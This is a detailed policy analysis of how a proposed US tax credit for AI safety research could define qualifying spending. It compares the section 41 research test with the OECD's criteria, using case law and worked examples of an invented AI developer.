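# Defining qualifying expenditure for an AI safety research tax credit

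## What the credit would pay for and why its definition matters

A research tax credit lowers the tax bill of a company that pays for research. The United States has had one since 1981, and Congress made it permanent in 2015. Since 2025, an advocacy group and two law professors have separately proposed a new credit for AI safety research, which is work meant to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. A developer that paid staff to look for dangerous behaviour in its AI systems would recover part of the cost through its taxes. Legislators would have to define the qualifying expenditure, meaning the spending that counts towards the credit. This is harder for AI safety than for most research because work that makes an AI system safer often makes it more useful as well, and the same engineers may work on both safety and usefulness, using the same computers.

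### How a research credit works

To calculate the credit, a company adds up its qualifying expenditure and multiplies all or part of it by the statutory rate. For the existing US credit, set out in section 41 of the tax code, the eligible costs are mainly wages, supplies, a share of payments to contract researchers and some payments for computer time, according to Tax Stringer, a newsletter for New York accountants. The work must also pass a four-part test of what counts as research.

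A credit comes off a company's tax, while a deduction comes off its income before the tax is calculated. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, a $10 million deduction saves a profitable company $2.1 million, while a $10 million credit saves it $10 million. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains that since July 2025 companies have again been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately. They can claim the section 41 credit alongside that deduction.

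Most research spending would happen without a subsidy, so the section 41 credit covers only spending above a base amount, a rough estimate of what the company would have spent anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022) describes two ways to calculate the credit. The regular credit is 20% of spending above a base that depends on the company's sales and its past ratio of research to sales. The simplified credit is 14% of spending above half the company's average over the previous three years. A company that spends $40 million this year, after averaging $35 million, has a base of $17.5 million and a simplified credit of $3.15 million. A 14% credit on all its spending would be $5.6 million. The Congressional Research Service judges the incremental design more efficient for increasing research, but reports no evidence that the base accurately measures what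 companies would have spent.

The usual economic case for subsidy is that companies cannot keep all the benefits of their research, because competitors reverse-engineer products and scientists change employers. Many studies in the same review estimate that the average return to society is two to four times the return to the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. Firms already refine the safety methods in their current systems, but they probably underinvest in exploratory research, where upfront costs are high and others share the gains. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers a reason why some safety work pays for itself. In its model, businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Subsidies still raise safety investment in that model,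 at public expense, but much of the money from a loosely defined credit would go to work that customers already finance.

### Safety research and capabilities research

AI developers build models, the trained software behind services such as ChatGPT or Claude. Capabilities research is meant to make models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic study of how laboratories divide their computing power, distinguishes it from safety research by result: capabilities research advances the frontier, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. That distinction is clear enough for an economic model, but a tax inspector has to classify past work from payroll records, which don't show whether the work will reduce later hazard.

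Evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability research often come up in debates about safety spending. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice break into a computer network. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour or get around its safeguards. Interpretability research examines how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Engineers cannot simply read this from the code because the model's internal values are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

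All three can serve either purpose. A developer can use an evaluation to decide whether a model is safe to release, or to find out what to improve in the next version. Advocates of interpretability also make a commercial case for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends public investment in the field partly to keep the U.S. technological edge and widen the adoption of AI.

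### The two proposals

In March 2025, the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the more detailed plan, a two-page memo called *AI Security Tax Incentive*. The memo proposes a 25% credit for qualifying investments in eight areas: AI governance, security, safety (in the narrow sense of robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. A company would have to spend more than it did the previous year, publish its findings subject to security redactions, and maintain a public safety framework that covers topics such as risk assessment and incident response. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would run the credit and could consult other agencies on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

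The list is broad, and each entry gets about a line of explanation. Human-AI collaboration, for example, covers research on effective ways for people and AI systems to interact, a description that also fits much ordinary product design.

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), University of Alabama law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel estimate that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Any such ratio depends on what one counts as safety. To address the imbalance, they propose a dedicated credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

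The proposed credit is modeled on the one Congress created in 1983 for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract commercial investment. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that the orphan drug credit worked by redirecting the next dollar inside companies that already had plenty of money, and that AI laboratories present the same problem. As evidence, Arbel cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had then secured but, by his account, gave the team 1% to 2%.

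The comparison is weaker on definition, because drug research has regulatory endpoints and AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Doron Narotzki of the University of Akron, reviewing an earlier working paper by the same two professors, reports that they concede this. In that paper they proposed starting with broad but verifiable categories of spending (workforce training in secure design, alignment research, testing against adversarial attack, and interpretability) and refining them as the field matures. They argued that waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities in the meantime.

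No legislature appears to have taken up either plan by December 2026. Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation was aiming its proposal at that year's budget reconciliation package, reasoning that Republicans would accept a financial incentive more readily than a regulation. The package became law in July 2025 with the immediate deduction for research in general but no safety credit. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers. The closest in form to a safety credit is the AI Workforce Training Act, the subject of FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, but it would not support safety research. It would give employers a credit for 30% of the cost of training staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and it went to committee in February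 2026, according to BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026).

The credit's aim has support beyond the tax specialists. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in 2026 that if automated AI research crosses defined risk thresholds, government should create incentives to move resources into safety work or wider use of existing AI. None of its recommendations names a tax credit in its heading.

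### What the $10 million is worth

Americans for Responsible Innovation also published an explainer, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, with an example that shows how much the size of the subsidy depends on wording. Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying investments. Applying the 25% rate gives $10 million. If that sum is a credit, as the memo's wording implies, Matrix's federal tax at 21% falls from $210 million to $200 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. On that wording, Matrix pays 21% on $990 million, which is $207.9 million, and saves $2.1 million, so the subsidy drops from 25 cents per dollar of safety research to about 5 cents.

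The gap is even wider for a developer with no profit, because an income tax exemption has no immediate value to a company with no taxable income. For such a company, the explainer includes the option of making the credit refundable, so that the government pays it out in cash, or letting the company sell or transfer it.

The previous-year rule is open to two readings as well. Haykel writes that its purpose is to reward new investment and avoid subsidising existing investment, which suggests a credit on the increase alone. Yet the example applies 25% to the whole $40 million. Suppose Matrix had spent $35 million the year before, a figure added here for illustration:

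| Amount to which the 25% applies | Saving if the result is a credit | Saving if the result is tax-exempt income |
|---|---|---|
| All $40 million | $10 million | $2.1 million |
| The $5 million increase | $1.25 million | about $0.26 million |

The largest figure is 38 times the smallest, although the research is the same in every cell. The whole-sum reading also creates a cliff, because Matrix would get no credit if it repeated last year's $35 million but about $8.75 million if it spent one dollar more.

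Whichever reading Congress chose, a base-year rule would require applying the definition of safety research to past spending too. Suppose Matrix spends the same $35 million on safety research in both years, and also spends $20 million each year on a training project that it has never labelled as safety. This year it relabels the project as safety research. If the project counts only in this year's total, safety spending appears to rise from $35 million to $55 million, and a 25% credit on the increase pays Matrix $5 million for no additional work. Applying one definition to both years removes the gain, but Matrix must then sort last year's wages and computing bills into categories that may not have existed when it spent the money. If the categories started broad and were refined later, Matrix would have to repeat this work after every revision.

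### An example developer

The effect of a definition is easier to follow in a single set of accounts. The example developer is an invented company with $100 million of annual spending that it labels as safety:

| Spending | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interpretability research | 12 |
| Mixed training project, serving both safety and capabilities | 30 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 10 |
| Computing and data | 25 |
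| Security | 8 |
| Research on bias and social effects | 5 |
| Payments to outside organisations | 6 |
| Work that the law already requires | 4 |
| Total | 100 |

Ignoring the base year, a 25% credit on all qualifying expenditure would give the company $25 million if its own labels determined what qualified, but $3 million if only the interpretability research did. The mixed training project alone accounts for $7.5 million of the difference. The computing bill could yield up to $6.25 million in credit, depending partly on what the computers were running.

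Those figures bear on Arbel's reply to the worry that capabilities work will pass as safety work. He calls this the most serious objection to such subsidies, and says that he and Eyal-Cohen design attestation and audit mechanisms to meet it. He also argues that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be economically irrational and would risk their reputations. He may be right about diversion, but relabelling takes much less effort. The example developer could claim its $30 million project by describing it differently, without moving a single engineer. Large sums could be relabelled in this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites one leading laboratory whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

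Misdirected money could also do harm. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) finds in a theoretical model that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often make matters worse. The credit therefore has to go specifically to safety work, because a general subsidy to developers who do some of it could backfire.

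It is sensible for the drafter to settle the questions in an order where each answer reduces the work that follows. The first is whether an activity is research, which means choosing between the US test and the criteria of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes widely used definitions of research. The second is whether that research counts as safety research, which is contentious for evaluations, security and bias studies. The drafter can then divide the cost of mixed projects, decide how much of the computing bill to admit and set the share allowed for outside organisations. Next come the conditions, including whether to pay for work that other laws already require and whether to insist on publication. The last decision is who rules on doubtful claims. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the technical expertise to do so.

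## Testing whether safety work is research under US law

The easiest definition of research to write into a safety credit is the one Congress already uses for the section 41 credit. IRS examiners apply it routinely, and decades of regulations and court cases have filled in its details. PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities* reproduces the current wording. Section 41(d) sets four conditions, and a project must meet all of them:

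1. The company treats the costs as domestic research or experimental expenditures under section 174A of the tax code.
2. It does the work to discover information that is technological in nature.
3. It intends to use that information to develop a new or improved business component, meaning something that it sells or uses in its business.
4. Substantially all of the activity belongs to a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

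The Treasury explains these conditions, with worked examples, in Regulation 1.41-4, which is online as the eCFR's *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research*.

### Research costs and uncertainty

The first condition, on the type of cost, used to refer to section 174. The July 2025 law put the deduction for domestic research in a new section, 174A, and changed the reference to match. The regulation still cited section 174 in August 2026, so a drafter who copies it would need to correct the cross-reference. The new wording makes little other difference to a safety credit, because section 41 separately excludes research done abroad. For example, work by a US developer's safety team in London does not qualify under either wording.

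The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, applies this condition in two steps. The court's *George v. Commissioner* (2026) explains that the claimant must first show uncertainty, meaning that the information available to it did not establish whether it could make the thing, by what method, or to what design. The claimant must then show that it investigated. Dated design notes and earlier test results help with the first step, and records of the tests help with the second. The court's *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2024) gives some idea of what counts as investigation. An email asking a supplier for specifications can count, but basic calculations on data the company already holds do not. Describing a problem and its eventual solution is not enough either.

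Uncertainty depends on the information available to the taxpayer, even if others in the field know more. The regulation does not require research to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals. If one developer discovers a defence against a type of attack and keeps it secret, a second developer can spend a year discovering the same defence and claim the credit. If the first had published, the second's claim would be weaker but might still succeed, since a defence that works on one model may fail on another. In *George*, a dispute over research on chickens, the court accepted that a drug maker's laboratory trials did not establish how the drug would perform on the claimant's own farms.

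The standard is still objective. A company cannot claim uncertainty just because its engineers overlooked results in their own files. The court cites an earlier case in which a flour miller, Siemer Milling, could not claim to be uncertain whether a machine would run above 3,600 revolutions per minute, because it had already run the machine at 5,000.

This rule is generous for a safety credit. The economic reason for the subsidy is that research produces knowledge that spreads to others, yet five developers could each collect a credit for privately learning the same thing. However, a stricter rule would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to know what every laboratory had discovered, including those that don't publish.

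### Technology, product and experiment

Most AI work easily meets the second condition, which is that the research must rely on principles of the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. The research can use existing technology. A patent (other than a design patent) is enough to prove this condition, although the IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) notes that it does not prove the others. Using computers is not enough by itself. A team that runs opinion surveys through a language model is still doing social science, which section 41 excludes.

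To meet the third condition, the claimant must name a business component, which is a product, process, computer program, technique, formula or invention that it will sell, lease, license or use in its business. In its guide, the IRS complains that taxpayers often put all their research into one broad category without identifying what it was for. A heading such as "alignment research" would invite that complaint. Project plans that link each experiment to a particular model or safeguard are better evidence. Companies will need them anyway, because reporting by business component becomes mandatory on the credit's tax form for 2026 returns, according to *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study* (Hehle, 2026).

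The choice of component can change a company's claim by a large amount. Section 41 treats a product and the process for making it as separate components. If research improves only the process, the company cannot count costs it would have incurred making the same product the usual way. In *George*, the IRS argued that the trials aimed to produce the same chickens more cheaply. The court found that the company was trying to produce healthier chickens, a better product, and allowed the feed costs of the test flocks it could identify, even though the company intended to sell the birds. An AI developer could similarly argue that a safer model is a better product, and try to claim the ordinary costs of training a model it would have trained anyway.

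The fourth condition requires a process of experimentation. The claimant identifies the uncertainty and one or more alternatives that might resolve it, then evaluates those alternatives by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The project does not have to succeed, but at least 80% of the research activity on the component must fit that description. Test plans and results are the natural evidence, including results for the options the claimant rejected.

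The experiment must also serve a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes relate to function, performance, reliability and quality, and exclude style, taste and cosmetic design. Including reliability helps safety work, because a developer can claim for making its model fail less often even if the model can do nothing new. Reliability does not cover every safety goal, since a model that dependably answers requests for help with a weapon is reliable in one sense. Teaching it to refuse would probably still count as an improvement in function or quality.

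### A filter with three designs

Suppose a developer wants a filter that blocks requests for help in making biological weapons. Its current filter misses 8% of disguised requests. The engineers have three candidate designs:

- a small model that reads each request before the main model sees it
- a larger model that reads both the request and the draft answer
- a detector that monitors the main model's internal values while it composes the answer

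The engineers do not know which design will catch the largest number of dangerous requests without turning away biology students or making the service too slow. They run all three designs on the same 20,000 test requests, adjust the designs and run them again.

For the first condition, the developer needs a note from the start of the project recording the 8% failure rate and the lack of any earlier result that settles the choice of design. Comparing the designs counts as the investigation. The work meets the second condition because it relies on computer science, and the third because the filter is software that forms part of a service the developer sells. For the fourth, the developer's purpose is to make the service more reliable, and it keeps the error rates and response times for all three designs, along with its reasons for rejecting two of them.

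The regulation gives two similar examples about software that spreads web traffic across several servers. In one, a company picks a standard method without testing any alternatives, and its work does not qualify. In the other, existing methods cannot handle the company's volatile traffic, so it designs and tests several new ones, and the work qualifies. The filter project resembles the second example. If the developer had copied a competitor's design, it might have received no credit, even for an equally good filter. Comparing three vendors' filters and buying the best would not qualify, because the regulation does not treat choosing among vendors' products as experimentation. Romine (2026), in *Spotting R&D Tax Credit Opportunities in Clients' Custom AI Projects*, warns that most AI adoption will never qualify, and that the evidence is hardest to assemble after the year has closed.

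Work on a component after it is ready for commercial use does not qualify, and the regulation includes debugging in that category. This affects safety work because users often find ways around a safeguard, such as a filter, only after it is released. A quick patch for one such workaround would probably not qualify, but a new project to redesign the filter could, since the regulation allows research on an improved version of a product already on sale. A separate exclusion rules out adapting the filter to one customer's requirements.

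### Research without a product

Section 41(d) requires research to relate to a new or improved business component "of the taxpayer", and some safety research has none. A developer might study how deceptive behaviour arises in small experimental models that it will never sell, or look for weaknesses common to its competitors' models. Siemer Milling lost a claim for testing new varieties of wheat partly because it failed to identify a business component.

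The developer can sometimes meet this condition by naming a tool as the component. If its engineers use an interpretability program to check each new model, that program may be the component. Naming one is harder for theoretical work or for findings meant mainly for other laboratories. The exploratory safety research that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes as probably underfunded therefore has the weakest claim under this condition. Section 41 has a separate provision for research with no specific commercial objective, but it covers only cash payments to universities and certain other organisations, not work by a company's own staff.

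A drafter could replace the business component with "an AI system, whether or not the taxpayer owns it". Much of the excluded research would then qualify, although theoretical work might still need its own wording. However, inspectors would no longer have a particular product to check the claim against.

### Software for internal use and the security line

Software that a company builds for its own administration must pass a further test. The rule for such "internal-use software" covers only software for general and administrative functions, which the regulation divides into financial management, human resources and support services. Support services include security and government compliance services, so a program that tracks the developer's legal reporting duties would be internal-use software. The request filter would not, because customers interact with it. A program built to run interpretability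 experiments is also exempt from the further test if the experiments themselves are qualified research.

Some software serves both staff and outsiders. A developer that cannot separate the outward-facing part may still count 25% of the qualifying cost if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use. For a $1 million monitoring system that meets those terms, the developer could count $250,000.

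Other internal-use software must pass the high threshold of innovation test, which has three requirements:

- The software would bring a substantial and economically significant improvement, such as lower cost or higher speed.
- The company commits substantial resources, with substantial technical uncertainty about whether it will recover them within a reasonable period.
- No product on the market would do the job without modifications that are themselves innovative and risky.

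The second requirement is demanding. In one of the regulation's examples, a company wants to run computing jobs on thousands of idle office machines, is uncertain whether it can build the necessary software, and meets the requirement. In another, a company has to connect two incompatible systems and does not yet know the right design, but knows it will find one in a reasonable time. That company does not meet the requirement, even though its uncertainty about design could have satisfied the ordinary test.

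The example developer spends $8 million on security, including $6 million on buying and running security tools. None of that $6 million qualifies. Choosing a vendor's product is not experimentation, and checking that it works as described is routine testing. Running it day to day involves no investigation.

The other $2 million pays for new methods of preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. If the team writes software to stop anyone copying the weights out of a data centre, and tests several designs against simulated thefts, the project can pass all four parts, but the innovation test may still exclude it. The regulation's examples of security services are video surveillance and the protection of physical assets from fire and theft. The developer could argue that guarding weights is part of running its product and has little in common with guarding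 a building. An inspector, who seems to have the easier case, could answer that the examples are not exhaustive and that no customer uses the software.

If the innovation test applies, the developer has to explain how it expected to recover $2 million from software that earns no revenue. It could point to the losses that a theft would cause, but any estimate would be speculative. The security line therefore adds either $2 million or nothing to qualifying expenditure. At a 25% rate, ignoring the base year, the credit is $500,000 or zero, compared with $2 million if the developer's own label determined what qualified. A legislature that wanted to encourage this work could exempt it from the innovation test and still exclude the $6 million of purchases and running costs.

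### Proof in court

Many claims fail for lack of proof, and the *George* case shows how much can depend on ordinary business records. George's of Missouri, a poultry company, claimed credits for trials of drugs, vaccines, feed additives and a new breed between 2012 and 2014. Consultants hired in August 2014 reviewed the company's records and interviewed its staff to identify the research. They calculated about $63.0 million of qualifying costs, all of it for chicken feed. The IRS rejected the claim, arguing among other things that the company had only tested products already on the market.

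The U.S. Tax Court went through the trials separately and accepted about $14.3 million, less than a quarter of the total:

| Trial | Costs accepted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite vaccine combined with an antibiotic, 2012 | $5.1 million | The company tested a new combination and compared the results with past flocks |
| The same combination, 2013 | None | The 2012 results had already resolved the uncertainty |
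| Higher dose of an older parasite drug | None | Feed records showed the usual dose |
| First probiotic | None | The trial was research, but no independent record identified the flocks |
| Two later probiotics | $7.3 million | Feed recipes and dates identified the flocks |
| Two-stage vaccination, 2014 | $1.5 million | Records identified flocks under only 6 of 133 contracts |
| New breed, 2014 | $0.4 million | The company ran a side-by-side comparison with coded records |

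The company received no credit for three other sets of trials because it could not show what it had tested, when, or on which birds. The court also found that the company had not substantiated its research costs for the base years. Claimants could face the same problem under any safety credit that pays only for an increase in spending.

The decision favoured companies on record-keeping. The IRS wanted records of the hours employees had spent on the vaccine trials, but the court accepted testimony and business documents instead. Tax Controversy 360's *Pilot models at scale*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as welcome because examiners had been pressing for highly detailed records. It also notes that the court accepted trials under normal production conditions as experiments. By the same reasoning, a developer's tests of a safeguard on live traffic could count as experiments, just as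 laboratory tests could.

The treatment in the 2013 vaccine trial had worked the year before. When it failed, the company suspected that the parasite had evolved, and argued that the failure proved there had been uncertainty all along. The court looked at what the company knew when the 2013 trial began. At that point, its own staff expected the treatment to work, and the company had not claimed to be testing it against a resistant parasite. People who attack AI systems also adapt, so a developer that repeats last year's tests should record beforehand what has changed, such as the model or the method of attack, and why the old results no longer resolve the uncertainty.

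The taxpayer fared worse in *Phoenix Design Group*. The firm designed heating, electrical, plumbing and fire protection systems for hospitals and laboratories, and claimed credits on more than 200 projects. The two sides agreed to try three of them as a sample. One was a science building at Vanderbilt University, on which employees had recorded 12,671 hours. The engineers there had solved difficult problems, such as how to keep moving air from disturbing a microscope that could examine atoms. The U.S. Tax Court held that none of the three projects was qualified research and upheld penalties. Maroney, a research credit specialist at the tax consultancy KBKG, attributes the loss to the firm's failure to prove that substantially all of its work was experimentation, and adds that complying with building codes is not enough. Safety engineers who apply an established standard to a new model could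 face the same objection, no matter how skilled their work is.

Showing that a product is new is not enough either. Justia's *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023) summarises an appeal by the parent of a shipbuilder that claimed the cost of 11 new vessels. The vessels were the first of their class, but the company lost because it could not prove what share of the activity had been experimental.

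AI tools complicate the evidence further. Two KPMG advisers, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026), found no guidance or case law on software that engineers develop with AI. They suggest recording the AI-generated designs that engineers reject and the technical reasons, which is sensible because it documents the alternatives. They also suggest that a bug report could be retitled as a "failed experiment", which is less convincing because a new title does not show that anyone compared alternatives. The court in *George* was also plainly suspicious of research that took shape only when the consultants arrived.

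### Capabilities research passes too

Suppose the developer in the filter example compares three designs for making its model write computer code faster. The model is a product, and the engineers are uncertain which design will work, rely on computer science, and test the alternatives systematically. The project passes on the same kind of evidence as the filter. The regulation lists "performance" next to "reliability" as a permitted purpose, and its example of software work that counts as experimentation involves handling web traffic.

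The four-part test therefore excludes purchasing, routine work and poorly documented claims, but it cannot distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The example developer's $6 million of security tools fails the test, while the $30 million mixed training project would not fail merely because the engineers were also trying to make the model more capable. If section 41(d) were the law's only definition, the safety credit would become a second general research credit for AI developers.

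## Using the OECD's research criteria instead

The main alternative to the four-part test is the definition that governments use to compile research statistics. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines research and development as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. This covers basic research, which has no particular application in view; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. A company's safety research could therefore count even if it never leads to a product.

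### The five criteria

An activity has to meet all five of the OECD's criteria, at least in principle:

- Novel: a company's project must aim at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying or reverse-engineering a competitor's work does not count.
- Creative: the project must pursue original ideas that are not obvious. Routine changes to a product fail, but a new method for a routine task can pass.
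- Uncertain: at the outset, nobody can say precisely what the project will produce or how much time and money it will take. A prototype that tests a risky technical idea meets this criterion, while a pre-production unit made to obtain a legal certificate does not.
- Systematic: the company plans and budgets for the work, and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
- Transferable or reproducible: researchers write down what they learned, including from failures, so that others can use it. The company may keep the record secret.

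The OECD cautions that it wrote these definitions for measurement. Misclassifying a project in a survey slightly distorts a national total, but doing so on a tax return changes what the company pays. A tax definition therefore has to hold up against claimants who have a financial interest in how their work is classified.

### Machine-learning projects

After widespread requests for guidance on software, the OECD released a consultation draft of *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* in February 2025 and published the final paper that June. The draft repeats the manual's rule that a software project is research only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to systematically resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. It also warns that people in the software business use the words "research" and "development" casually.

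The draft then goes through the usual phases of a machine-learning project:

| Phase | When the work counts |
|---|---|
| Planning | When it addresses technical uncertainties. Dealing with legal constraints does not count |
| Data preparation | When it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project |
| Building and training the model | Usually as experimental development at best, unless a separate project only studies the model's features |
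| Evaluation | When the research needs it, depending on the kind of uncertainty it resolves |
| Deployment | When technical uncertainty remains |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Rarely, unless the developer has to redo the whole cycle |

The exception for studying a model's features seems to fit interpretability research well. Monitoring has an exception too, because the OECD treats developing a new automated monitoring system as a separate project. A developer could therefore count the cost of developing a better way to detect misuse of its chatbot, but not the cost of the monitoring itself.

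Ordinary programming can also count if a research project needs it. The draft's example is routine software that makes laboratory equipment record the data for an experiment. If the software also serves other purposes, the company should count only the research share of its cost.

The OECD notes in the draft that as companies automate machine-learning development, more of it may become routine and stop counting as research. Under the manual, creativity also inherently involves a human contribution, and every project must have a researcher. It is therefore unclear how the criteria would apply to safety experiments that AI agents design and run. The credit's drafters could require a named researcher to choose the question and review the results, which would at least keep such projects within the definition.

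### British and Australian tax rules

The UK and Australia use similar ideas in their research tax incentives, although the OECD says that tax definitions do not necessarily match its own. A British claimant must identify an advance in science or technology and the uncertainty that stood in its way, much as the manual requires for software. According to the OECD's summary of the British guidance, a project that combines standard technologies can qualify if a competent professional could not readily deduce how to combine them. Research papers that treat a problem as unsolved can help show uncertainty. This would suit safety researchers, who often work on problems that others have described in print.

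Australia distinguishes core research, meaning the experiments themselves, from supporting research, which a company does mainly for the sake of those experiments. The OECD draft describes an official case study about an invented company that sells digital tools to farmers and wants to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. Experts cannot say in advance which combination of variables will work, so the company trains a model on different sets and tests the accuracy each time. These experiments count as core research because their outcome is uncertain, the company works systematically towards a conclusion, and the work could generate new knowledge.

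Newer Australian guidance applies the same approach to chatbots. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence-related activities and the R&D Tax Incentive*, which the tax consultancy Swanson Reed (2026) reported in June, gives three examples of a company whose chatbot looks up passages in documents before it answers. In the first, the company compares existing products and picks a suitable set, which is not core research. In the second, it reads about unproven ways of dividing documents into passages so that it can design an experiment, and this reading can count as supporting research. In the third, experts have said that they cannot predict how such a method will compare with the company's current one, and testing both on the same real documents can be core research.

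Much everyday safety work would fail this test. *Govt issues guide on R&D Tax Incentive eligibility for AI-related work* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that the department considers several common tasks unlikely to qualify as core research, including routine performance checks and adjusting a model's parameters when the effect is well understood. A developer that uses an established training method to make its model refuse one more type of request would probably get no tax credit for it.

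The distinction between core and supporting research may soon matter more. In May 2026 the Australian government announced that it would end the tax offset for supporting research and pay a higher rate for core research, according to the ATO's *Tax Reform* (2026). The change is due to start in July 2028. A company that spent months reading and planning before a short experiment could then claim only for the experiment.

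### Differences from US law

The novelty criterion is stricter than the US rule on uncertainty, which lets several developers claim for privately making the same discovery. Under the OECD criteria, a developer cannot claim for a defence that is already in use in the industry. That is closer to the economic purpose of the credit, but read literally, it would disqualify a developer even if a competitor was using the same defence in secret and neither the developer nor the tax inspector could have known. A safety credit should instead follow the British and Australian rules, under which the test is what an expert could have worked out from available knowledge.

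The manual accepts uncertainty about how much time and money a project will need, which is not enough under the US test. Software projects run late so often that a test accepting uncertainty about time would exclude very little. The 2025 draft, however, requires the uncertainty to be scientific or technical.

The largest difference is that the OECD counts research that produces new knowledge whether or not a product follows, while the business component requirement excludes much of this work from the section 41 credit. The manual expressly allows for companies that do basic research without expecting a commercial application in the short term. It also describes "oriented" basic research, which is meant to build a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised or expected problems. A study of how deception arises in small experimental models fits that description closely.

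Conversely, work that improves a product may add little to general knowledge. The consultancy Pattens summarises an Australian tribunal decision against a claimant whose adjustments had improved performance and served users better. The tribunal found no experiments based on hypotheses, and held that what the claimant had learned was relevant only to its own application. A safety team that keeps adjusting a chatbot until it stops giving dangerous advice could lose for the same reasons. Under US law, the improved chatbot would satisfy the business component requirement, but the team would still have to prove a process of experimentation.

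A US claimant keeps records to prove that it evaluated alternatives. Under the OECD criteria, the record is also part of what makes the work research, because knowledge that exists only in a researcher's head is lost when the researcher leaves. A safety team that abandons a failed method would have to write down why it failed. This modest requirement would be useful even in a credit that otherwise followed section 41.

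### The $12 million interpretability line

The example developer's interpretability spending covers three projects. The largest costs $8 million and studies how models represent information, for example whether different models store the same idea in similar ways. It is not tied to any product. Another $3 million goes on a tool for debugging the company's own model. The remaining $1 million pays a team to repeat a published result.

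The $8 million project has no business component, so it fails the US test. The developer could name its experimental software as the component, but could then claim only for developing that software. Under the OECD criteria, the project is basic research, and the full $8 million counts if the team is looking for something new to the field and records what it finds.

Under US law, the whole $3 million spent on the debugging tool qualifies if the developer keeps good records. The tool is software that the developer uses in its business, and the engineers test several ways of tracing a wrong answer to the part of the model that produced it. Building a new tool is also different from the post-release debugging that section 41 excludes. Under the OECD's criteria, the $3 million counts only if the engineers have to invent a tracing method. Adapting one that other laboratories already use does not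 count, even if it takes a year.

The replication is the hardest to classify. Suppose the team repeats the study on the same public model to check the original result. The US test excludes this work because it does not relate to the developer's own products or processes. The manual excludes copying as a way to gain knowledge, but accepts that a project to reproduce an existing result may be novel if it finds discrepancies. Taken literally, that would give the developer the credit only if the team refuted the result. Yet confirming the result may be just as valuable, particularly if other laboratories plan to rely on it for safety. A tax rule should instead accept a replication if, before starting, the team wrote down a specific technical reason to doubt the result.

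| Project | Qualifies under section 41(d) | Qualifies under the OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|
| How models represent information | None | $8 million |
| Debugging tool | $3 million | $3 million if the method is new to the industry, otherwise none |
| Repeating a published result | None | $1 million if the team is testing a specific doubt, otherwise none |
| Total | $3 million | $8 million to $12 million |

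At a 25% rate, ignoring the base year, the credit is $750,000 under the US test and between $2 million and $3 million under the OECD criteria.

### What a tax authority gives up

The OECD criteria fit safety research better. They cover the exploratory work that companies have the least commercial reason to fund, and exclude subsidies for methods that competitors already use. Under these criteria, the example developer can also claim for the $8 million project, which is the most likely to produce knowledge useful to other laboratories.

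Using the OECD's criteria would make tax bills less predictable. Examiners who apply the US test have case law and the 80% rule to rely on, but creativity has no comparable threshold. To judge novelty, examiners would have to keep up with a field that changes within months. The OECD also relies on cooperation to resolve doubt. It recommends regular informal contact between statisticians and the companies they survey, and encourages companies to make "reasonable and prudent judgements" when they report. A company with $2 million at stake may interpret "prudent" in its own favor.

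Some companies may also resist dividing their work as the criteria require. The OECD draft cites Amazon, which told the US securities regulator that it researches, designs, develops and maintains products simultaneously, and that any line between research and other costs would be imprecise. An AI developer that worked the same way would struggle to show which part of its spending was systematic research.

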